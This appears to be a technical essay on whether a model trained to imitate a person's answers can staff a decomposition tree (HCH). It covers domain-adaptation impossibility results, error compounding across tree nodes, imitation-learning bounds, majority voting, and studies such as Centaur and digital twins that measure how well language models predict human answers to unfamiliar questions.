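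λ itself remains, and nobody can generally estimate it without human answers to tree questions, because half of it is an error rate on exactly those answers. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show why no clever algorithm gets around this. Imagine two people who give identical answers to every collected question and opposite answers to every tree question. A learner sees the same data in both cases, so it produces the same predictor, and that predictor's error rates on the two people add up to 1. For one of them, it is wrong at least half the time.

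The theorems cover any learning algorithm and any number of collected answers and unanswered tree questions. They hold when only one of D and λ is small, and success is guaranteed only when both are. They also hold under pure covariate shift, so having the same Hugh answer at every node does not guarantee success.

One example in the impossibility paper alternates collected and tree points along a line and gives the two sets opposite answers. Predictors that switch their answer at a single threshold can barely separate the two sets, so D is tiny, but the threshold that fits the collected points gives wrong answers on nearly all the tree points. Even and odd numbers alternate in the same way. If people had judged only even 100-bit numbers, "not prime" would always have been correct, and a predictor that used only a number's size could not detect that odd numbers were different.

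Some recent learning algorithms can reject a batch of new data instead of producing a predictor when they detect a shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this type that assume nothing about the new distribution. Rejecting a whole batch is cruder than passing single questions to a person. Accepting a batch also doesn't show that λ is small, because the standard guarantee Stavropoulos describes still includes λ.

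Human answers to a random sample of tree questions could be used to estimate λ, but they would also measure E(T) directly. Adding them to the collected answers for training may not improve the predictor much. For one broad family of regression problems, *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds that, outside a special regime, training on both sets does about as well as training on the better one alone.

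### Assuming that answers change smoothly

A person is unlikely to reverse every answer below depth 3. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case bounds give too much weight to such rare cases. They put a probability distribution over the possible combinations of collection, tree and answering rule, and measure how uncertain the tree answers remain after the learner has seen its data. This uncertainty sets a minimum error for any learner. The result is less pessimistic, but it depends on the distribution chosen at the start, so it still requires an assumption about how people answer unfamiliar questions.

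One candidate is smoothness, meaning that similar questions have similar answers. In the prime-counting tree, each extra bit roughly halves the count, so the logarithm of the count falls in a nearly straight line as the prefix grows. Extending the line from prefixes of up to three bits gives about the right count at 100100, and the bad answer of 10³⁰ is far from that line. The same method fails on an ordinary scale, where the counts for two and three bits are about 4.6 × 10²⁷ and 2.3 × 10²⁷, and a straight line through them reaches zero at four bits.

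The line also stops being useful near the bottom of the tree. A prefix of 87 bits covers 8,192 numbers, about 119 of them prime, and the line's estimate of that count should usually be within about 10 percent. At 100 bits, each question covers a single number, so the count is 1 or 0, and every prime sits between two even numbers whose counts are 0. Smoothness therefore works at most levels of the tree but for very few of its questions, since only about one question in 8,000 in a full tree has 87 bits or fewer.

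*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that learners can extrapolate well beyond the training region for holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough for a power series to describe them. For functions with only ordinary smoothness, *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) shows that no number of bounded derivatives can make up for too little training data where the new questions fall.

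### Assuming that the model class contains the person

If the person's answers follow a formula with a few unknown parameters, the collected answers only have to determine those parameters. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary unweighted training is then the best method up to a constant factor, even if W is infinite. With n collected answers, the excess loss falls in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S measures how precisely the collected answers determine each parameter and I_T measures how much the loss on tree questions depends on each one.

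Suppose people's estimates scatter randomly around the line for the primes, which has two parameters, a slope and a starting height. If the collected prefixes are evenly split between one, two and three bits, the trace is 2 with no shift, 25 for questions about six-bit prefixes, and about 5,000 for 60-bit prefixes. Reaching the same accuracy as with no shift therefore takes about 12 times as many answers at six bits and 2,500 times as many at 60. The ratio bound, by contrast, gives no guarantee however many answers are collected.

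The formula is wrong at 100 bits, and more answers about short prefixes won't correct it. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to contain something close to the truth. But if we add one parameter that changes only the answers to prefixes longer than three bits, the collected answers contain no information about it, so I_S has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds. A class large enough to contain a model of a real person probably has many such parameters.

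### Assuming one rule at every depth

Analyses based on W treat learning as impossible when the tree contains questions that could never appear in the collection. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) points out that this can be too pessimistic if the two sets of questions are related in some underlying way. In the prime-counting tree, they are related by the splitting rule, which is the same at every depth.

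In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) calculate how long the training examples must be for a learner to apply a shared rule correctly to longer inputs. They consider finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of c states they are in. A learner that picks the simplest automaton consistent with the correct answers for all strings up to length 2c − 2 will be right on every longer string. Recognising prefixes that start with 0, whose count is always zero, takes three states, so strings of up to four bits are enough. Recognising multiples of 3 also takes three states, so a learner could rule out a third of all 100-bit numbers as non-prime after seeing only numbers of up to four bits. No finite automaton can recognise primes, so this shortcut also stops working at the leaves.

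The guarantee depends on knowing c, but nobody knows how complicated a rule a person follows. Context-free grammars can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. A learner may eventually find the right grammar, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient training length from the grammar's size.

Their learner also has unlimited computing power and always prefers the simplest rule, so it would avoid a rule with an exception at 100100, which takes extra states. Real networks aren't guaranteed to do this. Chen and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind current language models, fail to generalize to longer inputs on most of the algorithmic tasks tested. Christiano's essay on active learning sets a stricter standard and requires a solution to work even if the predictor's errors are adversarial. Under that standard, a bad answer at 100100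 is possible even if the predictor does perfectly on every other prefix.

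## How do errors on single sub-questions add up at the root?

Suppose Ĥ has a 1 percent chance of error at each node of a binary tree of depth 10, independently of the other nodes. The tree has 2,047 nodes, so a run contains about 20 wrong answers on average. If the root is right only when every node is right, the chance that the root is right is 0.99²⁰⁴⁷, or about one in 860 million.

We might accept a 5 percent chance that at least one node fails. That chance is at most the sum of the nodes' separate chances of failing, whether or not their errors are independent. If each node gets an equal share of the 5 percent, Ĥ can be wrong on only 0.0024 percent of tree questions, or about one in 41,000. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take about 123,000 human answers to randomly chosen tree questions, all matching Ĥ's answers.

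This is too pessimistic for many trees, because some errors never reach the root. If a node has to pick the cheaper of two bus routes, a cost estimate that is off by 5 percent usually doesn't change the answer. Errors are more likely to reach the root in the prime counter, because its nodes add up whatever they receive.

### When higher nodes absorb some errors

A toy model shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Call an answer wrong if it differs from the one that a tree staffed by people would give at the same node. Each node above the leaves receives b sub-answers, and each wrong one spoils the node's own answer with probability s. The node also makes a fresh error with probability ε. While errors are rare, the error rate h levels above the leaves is about

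ε × (1 + bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)ʰ).

If bs is below 1, this sum stays under ε/(1 − bs) however tall the tree is. If bs is above 1, the error rate grows with each level until so many answers are wrong that it plateaus.

With b = 2 and s = 0.4, bs is 0.8, and an ε of 1 percent gives a limit of 5 percent. With s = 0.6, bs is 1.2 and there is no such limit. The formula slightly overstates the error because it counts a parent's error twice when two wrong sub-answers would each cause it. The table corrects for this, assuming that errors in different branches are independent.

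| Errors that Ĥ makes itself | Root error, s = 0.4 | Root error, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at every node, depth 10 | 4.3% | 24% |
| 1% at every node, unlimited depth | 4.6% | 58% |
| 50% at the leaves and 1% elsewhere, depth 10 | 7.2% | 57% |

The last row is the most relevant to distribution shift, because shift may cause most of its errors at the bottom of the tree. With s = 0.4, half the leaves can be wrong and the root is still right about 93 percent of the time. With s = 0.6, making Ĥ ten times as accurate only allows about 13 more levels before the root error is back where it was.

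Shift can also push s over the threshold. Ĥ learned only from sensible sub-answers, so it may use an impossible one that a person would reject. A tree of people could then have an s of 0.4 and a tree of predictors an s of 0.6, even if the two are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Measuring s would require giving people and models deliberately wrong sub-answers and comparing what they do.

*FoE* (2026) uses a similar model for errors in the written reasoning of language models. Each error produces ρ further errors on average, so the expected total stays bounded if ρ is below 1 and grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps if ρ is above 1.

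Nodes can also fail by leaving things out. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates these losses from public logs of AI agents, in which about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another went off target. With these errors included, a two-level system keeps about 54 percent of the findings that a single agent would keep, and a four-level system keeps 15 percent. These figures probably overstate the losses for our purposes, because they count a search result as lost if the agent's next turn doesn't mention it, and a careful person would have ignored some of those results too. The paper also describes how depth helps by reducing what the root reads. With 1,000 findings and three levels, the root reads ten items and has far fewer chances to pick up an error.

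### Wrong answers that change the next question

In the toy model, the questions are fixed before the tree runs. In practice, one wrong answer can change which questions come next, as in the example of the sitcom writer's books.

A question about the wrong writer's books looks ordinary, so it contains no sign of the mistake. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) constructs an extreme case, in which a system moves down a binary tree with one correct turn at every node. Nodes off the correct path are statistically indistinguishable from nodes on it, so later observations contain no information about an earlier wrong turn. The branches never merge, so the system also can't return to the correct path. In other cases, the wrong answer produces an input unlike anything in training, and Ĥ's error rate on that input may be far above 1 percent.

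This feedback is a familiar problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert over a series of steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose there are T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner errs at an average rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. After that, it may do badly at every remaining step, which adds a loss of at most T. The total extra loss is therefore at most T²ε.

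Some problems are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output. With an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, it makes about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one if it were always given the correct previous item.

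The bound grows with the square of T only if mistakes are hard to undo. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε for cases where the expert could take over after any single mistake and finish with at most u extra loss. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which can be high even when its error rate on the expert's transcripts is low. Their algorithm DAgger therefore collects the expert's choices in situations the learner has reached.

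### Training on complete transcripts

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from transcripts alone can avoid the square. In their setting, one model handles every step, the class of candidate models contains the expert, and training minimises log loss. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is at most

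8R × ln(2M/δ) / n,

where n is the number of complete transcripts, M is the number of candidate models, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The number of steps doesn't appear. If only the final result counts, so that R = 1, a million candidate models and a δ of 5 percent require about 2,800 transcripts for a shortfall of 5 percent, whether each transcript has ten steps or a thousand. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the requirement grows in proportion to the number of steps.

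The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The expert's run and the learner's run are identical up to their first disagreement, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever run we follow. That removes the penalty for moving from the expert's situations to the learner's.

The result has several limits:

- When the expert's choices vary, as people's do, and every step earns a reward, the worst case again requires a number of transcripts that grows with the square of the number of steps. The number doesn't depend on length if only the final result counts.
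- *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the square in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training. Foster and colleagues get around this by having one model share its parameters across all steps.
- If no candidate model matches the expert, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that ordinary next-token training can fall behind the best candidate by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. Avoiding this growth is possible in principle but appears to be computationally hard.
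- If the expert makes random slips and the learner is supposed to match the expert without them, transcripts alone can become hopelessly inefficient. According to Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, the number needed grows exponentially with length. With slips at 5 percent of steps, 100 steps multiply it by roughly 190.

HCH is supposed to reproduce Hugh as he is, including his mistakes, so the last problem arises only for designers who want something better than Hugh. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions vary continuously, as a robot's steering angles do. Written answers are discrete, and for discrete actions errors grow at most polynomially.

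### From a sequence to a tree

We can treat a decomposition tree as a sequence by listing the calls to Ĥ in the order the system makes them. Usually only the root answer matters. Until Ĥ's first mistake, the run is the same as one in which people answer every question, so with N calls the root is wrong with probability at most Nε. This is the simple sum from the start of this section. It holds even when wrong answers change later questions, provided ε is the average error on the inputs that arise when people answer every question in the tree. The bound becomes quadratic in N only if we count all the wrong answers in the tree.

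Even then, the square overstates the damage if each sub-question goes to a separate worker who sees nothing else. A bad split can spoil the questions below it but can't affect other branches. In the 2,047-node tree, a node and its descendants total about ten nodes on average. If 1 percent of splits are bad, they spoil at most about 205 nodes on average, or a tenth of the tree. Errors can spread between branches more easily when a person asks sub-questions one at a time and uses the first answer to word the second.

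The result on complete transcripts is harder to use. The number of steps no longer appears in the formula, but each transcript still needs a human answer at every step. A complete transcript of this tree contains 2,047 human answers, so 2,800 transcripts would take about 5.7 million answers. If people answer only the top three levels, they produce no complete transcripts and the guarantee doesn't apply.

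One advantage of trees is that designers know exactly how the system turns answers into later inputs. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) finds that when the learner knows how its actions lead to new situations, the best achievable growth in error falls from the square of the number of steps to the 3/2 power. This knowledge helps the learner plan around unfamiliar inputs, but the learner still doesn't know how a person would answer them.

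### Accurate answers that don't fit together

Ĥ can predict each answer as well as its information allows and still get a combination of answers wrong. Suppose a person is adding up the costs of a bus route that has one bridge toll. One sub-question asks how many tolls to include under road costs, and another asks the same about vehicle costs. The person always puts tolls in the same category, but the collected answers don't show which one, so Ĥ's best prediction for either question is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

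The person's two answers always add up to 1. The tree calls Ĥ separately for each question, so its total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. No predictor with the same information could have a lower expected log loss on either question, so Ĥ's excess log loss over such a reference is zero. But the distribution of the tree's total is at distance 0.5 from that of the person's total.

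Scoring answers one at a time doesn't test whether the predictor gets combinations of answers right. Testing combinations requires asking the same person several questions, and a large tree depends on combinations of far more answers than anyone could check. So we have little hope of making g(Ĥ) a faithful forecast of g(H) for a large computation.

g(Ĥ) might still be useful in its own right. We can think of each call as consulting a slightly different version of the person, with habits drawn at random from those the model considers possible. The tree is then a collaboration among near-copies of one person, who may disagree about tolls but can still work together. The copy at the root could simply write in both sub-questions where tolls belong.

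This seems reasonable for differences in bookkeeping, but it depends on the copies being only slightly different, which requires Ĥ to model the person well. On unfamiliar questions deep in the tree, Ĥ may have very little information about how the person would respond, and the copies could differ in ways that a clearer instruction wouldn't fix.

### Asking the same question several times

Sampling Ĥ's answer three times and taking the majority reduces random errors. If each sample is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This cuts an error rate of 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. The chance of an error-free run of the 2,047-node tree rises from one in 860 million to 54 percent, and five samples per question raise it to 98 percent.

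*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts how John von Neumann used this kind of redundancy to show that unreliable components can carry out a long computation with reasonable accuracy if each fails rarely enough. His circuits alternate between computing and correcting errors. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the exact limit on each component's failure rate at (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 percent, for tree-shaped circuits whose components have two inputs. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) studies such limits for components with more than two possible outputs.

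Designers can manage an independent error rate of 1 percent by adding redundancy. A plain decomposition tree has none, because sibling nodes answer different questions and a vote among them can't correct an error.

For questions with several possible answers, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* calculates how many samples each call needs when the most common answer is chosen. The number depends on how much more often the right answer appears than the most common wrong one. With ten possible answers, a gap of 50 percentage points and 2,047 calls, 104 samples per call keep the chance of any error across the calls below 5 percent. Doubling the number of calls adds only about six samples per call.

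All of this assumes that the samples err independently and that the right answer is the most likely one. If a predictor has a 1 percent chance of error on every question, a majority vote of three samples reduces its error to about 0.03 percent. A predictor that is always right on 99 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest has the same average error, but voting leaves it at 1 percent.

Distribution shift tends to produce errors of the second kind. If Ĥ was trained only on prefixes of up to three bits, it may answer 10³⁰ at 100100 every time. If it gives that answer only 60 percent of the time, majority voting raises the error rate to 65 percent with three samples and about 98 percent with 101. Using several models doesn't necessarily help, because models trained on the same collected answers may share the same gap.

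Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, describe a middle case in which all the voters are right or wrong together with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. If ρ is 0.3 and each voter is wrong 1 percent of the time, three votes reduce the error to 0.32 percent, and no number of votes can bring it below 0.3 percent. At 0.32 percent, only about one run in 700 of the 2,047-node tree would be free of errors. Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations built on its own assumptions, so the value of ρ for a real predictor is still an open question.

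Voting also changes what the tree imitates. If a person answers "no" 90 percent of the time, the majority answer from three samples of a perfect Ĥ is "no" 97 percent of the time. The majority answer may be an improvement, but it no longer copies the person accurately. For written answers, a system also needs a way to decide which ones agree, since three sensible replies may have no sentence in common.

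### Errors that the predictor foresees

In the prime-counting tree, a bad answer can affect the root even if the system never requests it. The Arbital essay therefore requires the predictor to be ready to answer every question in the tree acceptably, whether or not it comes up.

The error travels up one level at a time. If Ĥ predicts that its own answer at 100100 will be far too large and that the person will add it in, then an inflated total is the correct prediction at 10010. The same reasoning applies at 1001, 100 and on up to the root. Sampling the root answer three times wouldn't help, because each sample reflects the same predicted mistake.

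A predictor that didn't foresee its own mistake might give a sensible count at the root. It would be worse at predicting what a person would say with its help, but closer to the truth about primes. Better self-prediction can therefore carry errors up to the root more reliably. Christiano still thinks solving the problem requires self-prediction, and one approach he considers is to have the predictor look for questions it will answer badly.

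Comparing Ĥ with a person at the root may not reveal the problem. A careful person would reject 10³⁰ but might accept double the correct count at 100100, which would make the total at the root about 3 percent too high. A person who answers the root question using Ĥ's sub-answers gets the same inflated total that Ĥ predicted, so the two match. The same is true at each of the five nodes between the root and 100100. Ĥ and the person disagree only at 100100, one question in an enormous tree.

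## How well do current models predict human answers to unfamiliar questions?

The calculations so far have assumed an error rate for Ĥ. Several research groups have measured how well language models predict people's answers, including answers about topics or tasks missing from the training data. All of these studies used questions that researchers wrote or took from existing surveys and experiments, rather than machine-generated sub-questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about decomposition trees.

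### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. The team started from Llama 3.1, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, and trained a small number of added parameters on Psych-101, a set of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose, in order. Training counted only the errors in predicting the choices.

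Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in Psych-101 and tested it on the rest. Three further tests departed from the training data. The first changed the story in a familiar game from spaceships to magic carpets. The second used a game with three options, while similar games in Psych-101 had either two options or more than three. The third used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test, a domain they had deliberately kept out of the training data.

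The table gives the average log loss. These studies use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits, and an even guess between two options scores 0.69. The last column covers models that psychologists had designed for each experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
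| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some experiments offer more options or produce more erratic choices than others. Centaur's lead over plain Llama is more informative. It is 0.14 on familiar experiments and 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27 on the three unfamiliar ones, so the benefit of training on human choices didn't fade as the experiments became less like the training data. The lead doesn't measure how close Centaur came to the best possible score on the new tasks.

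In another test, a game of repeated choices between two options, Centaur was given its own earlier choices instead of a person's, as Ĥ is in a tree. It averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. But similar averages don't mean that the individual choices matched, and the game's fixed rules limit how unfamiliar the later inputs can get.

### Does Centaur use the question?

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, the main published criticism, attributes much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models to shortcuts based on patterns in a person's earlier choices. Centaur beat those models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, but did worse than them on other tasks where it lacked the earlier choices.

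Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested three altered prompts on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and when they were replaced with an order to choose J every time. When the prompt contained only the list of past choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four. It did best with the original prompts, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

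The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transcript after it showed a person pressing other keys. That person evidently wasn't following the instruction, and a good predictor should have accounted for that. The list of bare choices is harder to dismiss.

In a larger study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) found that past choices alone are usually not enough to predict human answers. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the prompts for 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and the results they got with phrases like "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still with the choices alone.

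Those altered prompts also look unlike anything in the training data, which may explain part of the drop. On a strange prompt, a cautious predictor would give every option about the same probability and score close to random guessing. These models did worse, so they must have put too much probability on wrong answers. Ĥ could do the same on an odd sub-question.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. The article also quoted Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought that tests on four tasks didn't refute the wider research programme but did shift the burden of proof. In later work, the developers reported that Centaur also predicted people better than the original model did on experiments outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.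 This is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show which parts of the prompt Centaur uses.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters less for Ĥ, because a decomposition tree only needs the predictions. Reliance on past choices is a bigger concern, because a worker in a tree often starts with a single question and no record of the person's earlier choices. If Centaur is accurate mainly because it has been given fifty of someone's choices, its score is little evidence of how well it would predict that person's first choice.

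### Survey questions on new topics

Surveys cover a wider range of subjects than laboratory games and don't depend on long records of past choices. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how groups of Americans, such as people living in the South, split across the answers to multiple-choice questions. Their training set, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They tested the models on 22 groups, using about 500 questions from other rounds of the same panel, which covered some new topics, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

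Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the prediction into the real distribution. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" therefore adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "very unlikely". The bottom row of the table comes from resampling the human respondents and shows how much the results would vary if the survey drew a different sample.

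| Prediction | Other rounds of the panel | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

With prompting alone, Llama covers 27 percent of the distance between an uninformed guess and the human limit on both surveys. After training, it covers 57 percent on the first and 64 percent on the second. The trained model did no worse on another institution's survey, which is encouraging for Ĥ. However, both columns are for unfamiliar questions, so comparing them doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses when it leaves familiar ones. Both surveys also put carefully edited questions with fixed options to the general public, whereas sub-questions in a tree would be unedited.

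### A population or one person

SubPOP predicts how groups answer, whereas HCH puts the same person, Hugh, at every node. If half the population counts bridge tolls under road costs and half under vehicle costs, predicting 50 percent for each category matches the population exactly. But someone who always uses the same category is fully predictable, so for that person the prediction incurs one bit of avoidable log loss on every such question. A tree that uses this prediction behaves as if a different member of the population answered at each node.

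Designers could accept this and define H as a worker chosen at random. The right target would then be the distribution of answers across the whole pool of workers. Predicting only the average answer would still not be enough, because it may be an answer no worker would give. For example, the average number of tolls to include under road costs is half a toll.

A faithful HCH requires predicting one person's answers, while a tree staffed by interchangeable workers requires predicting the full spread of answers across a population. Models predict individuals less well than groups, as work on digital twins shows. A digital twin is a model that tries to answer new questions as a particular person would, usually by reading that person's earlier answers.

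One widely used test comes from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset covering just over 2,000 Americans. As *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes it, a model reads a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others from 17 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy was 71.7 percent. *Twin-2K-500* reports similar results for all of the more than a dozen variations tried. Training the model on 500 examples gave 69.6 percent.

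People don't always repeat their own answers, so the dataset includes a later wave in which they answered the held-out questions again. The twins' accuracy was 87.7 percent of the accuracy of people's own earlier answers, which implies that those earlier answers were about 82 percent accurate. Researchers often treat this retest accuracy as a human ceiling.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person's own earlier answers do, so self-agreement isn't a strict ceiling. Someone who says "no" 90 percent of the time and "yes" otherwise matches their own earlier answer 82 percent of the time, while a model that always predicts "no" is right 90 percent of the time. That model would score 110 percent of the ceiling without capturing any of the person's variation.

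Uninformed predictions also score well on this ratio. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from an earlier project that built twins from interviews, again relative to how consistently people answered. The twins scored 0.83 on General Social Survey questions, but a model given only demographic details scored 0.74, so the interviews closed about a third of the remaining gap to the retest score. The same twins scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games. The games were probably furthest from what the interviews covered, because they asked people to make decisions instead of describing themselves.

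*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a much less favourable result. It compared people with their digital twins, language models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information.

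A model's predictions can be highly accurate but correlate weakly with people's answers. If 80 percent of people agree with each statement in a survey, a model that always predicts agreement is 80 percent accurate but cannot identify who disagrees. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested made predictions close to those they would have made for people in general. The evidence that a model captured individuals was reasonably convincing only for GPT-4, and even then it was limited.

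### Carrying a person's habits to a new task

Psych-101 doesn't track individuals across experiments, so Centaur couldn't learn how a person's behaviour in one task predicts their behaviour in another. To make this possible, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data from 601 people, each of whom did six of twelve tasks. The tasks involved learning from rewards, weighing risks, judging categories or sharing money. Their model uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict the same person's choices in another.

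To check that the model used the personal information, the researchers swapped in a stranger's record. The right person's record gave a lower loss in all four categories, by 0.038 on average, or about 0.055 bits per choice. This difference is small for a single answer but adds up over a tree of sub-questions. Christiano's essay on active learning allows an excess of one bit over a day's questions, and a predictor that loses 0.055 bits per answer reaches that limit after about 18 answers. Even a stranger's record gave better predictions than no record, so the model also learned something about people in general from these records.

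The benefit nearly disappeared on tasks missing from the new training data. Averaged over the twelve tasks, the loss was 1.010 for Cross-Centaur and 1.016 for a version of Centaur built on the same base model. Cross-Centaur did worse on three of the twelve. Asano and colleagues describe generalization to entirely new kinds of task as an open problem.

Basic personal details seem to help even less. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompts. This improved predictions of individuals by at most 0.02 standard deviations and in some cases made them worse, possibly because the transcripts already reveal more about a person than their age does. If so, personal details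 might be more useful at a node with no history, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Which way the errors lean

Several of these studies found errors that don't scatter randomly but lean towards typical or correct answers and away from human variety.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and made small wording changes that altered their meaning. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, but −0.32 to someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini's average rating rose slightly with the same change, from 3.70 to 3.81.

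Human ratings also varied much more than the model's, with standard deviations of 1.46 for the first version and 2.34 for the second, compared with 0.14 and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is a general-purpose assistant with no special training on human ratings, so a trained Ĥ might do better. But the error is worrying for a tree, where questions about primes that start with 100100 look almost identical to questions about primes that end with it.

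Training on human behaviour partly restores variety. Centaur reproduced people's mix of strategies in the spaceship game, including the two extremes. When Asano and colleagues used Cross-Centaur to predict how well different people would do in a two-option game, it got the overall tendency right, but its predictions varied less than people's actual performance.

Models can also be too capable to predict people well. According to Science (2025), critics of Centaur pointed out that it could recall more digits than people can. Similarly, Binz and colleagues found that models that developers had turned into assistants predicted people worse than the original models did, especially in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human habits and biases that the original model had captured. The assistants were also less accurate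 at picking people's answers, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain their worse predictions.

A predictor whose answers vary too little may also lose useful behaviour that only some people show. If one person in five would refuse to use a suspicious sub-answer but Ĥ gives refusal a probability of 1 percent, the tree loses nearly all of those refusals.

### Whether scale and newer models help

Oh and Gobet tested most directly whether larger models narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and tested them on new people in familiar experiments and on 18 experiments outside the training data. Their main comparison uses five Qwen3 models and three Llama models with similar limits on prompt length.

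| Change in log loss | Familiar experiments | Unfamiliar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a tenfold larger Qwen3, before training on human choices | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| The same, after training | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from a tenfold larger Llama, before training | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| The same, after training | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Before training, larger models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar experiments. After training, all eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on unfamiliar ones. The gap is therefore smaller for larger models, partly because there is little left to gain on familiar experiments. Training did not increase the benefit of size on unfamiliar experiments.

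All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, a Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on unfamiliar ones. A small model trained on millions of human choices was usually worse at predicting people in a new experiment than a larger model trained on none of those choices. A designer who tested Ĥ only on held-out collected questions could easily miss this weakness.

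Training on more people from the same 160 experiments had diminishing returns. For the largest model, successive doublings of the training data improved the familiar score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Oh and Gobet think a wider range of experiments would probably help more, but they did not test this.

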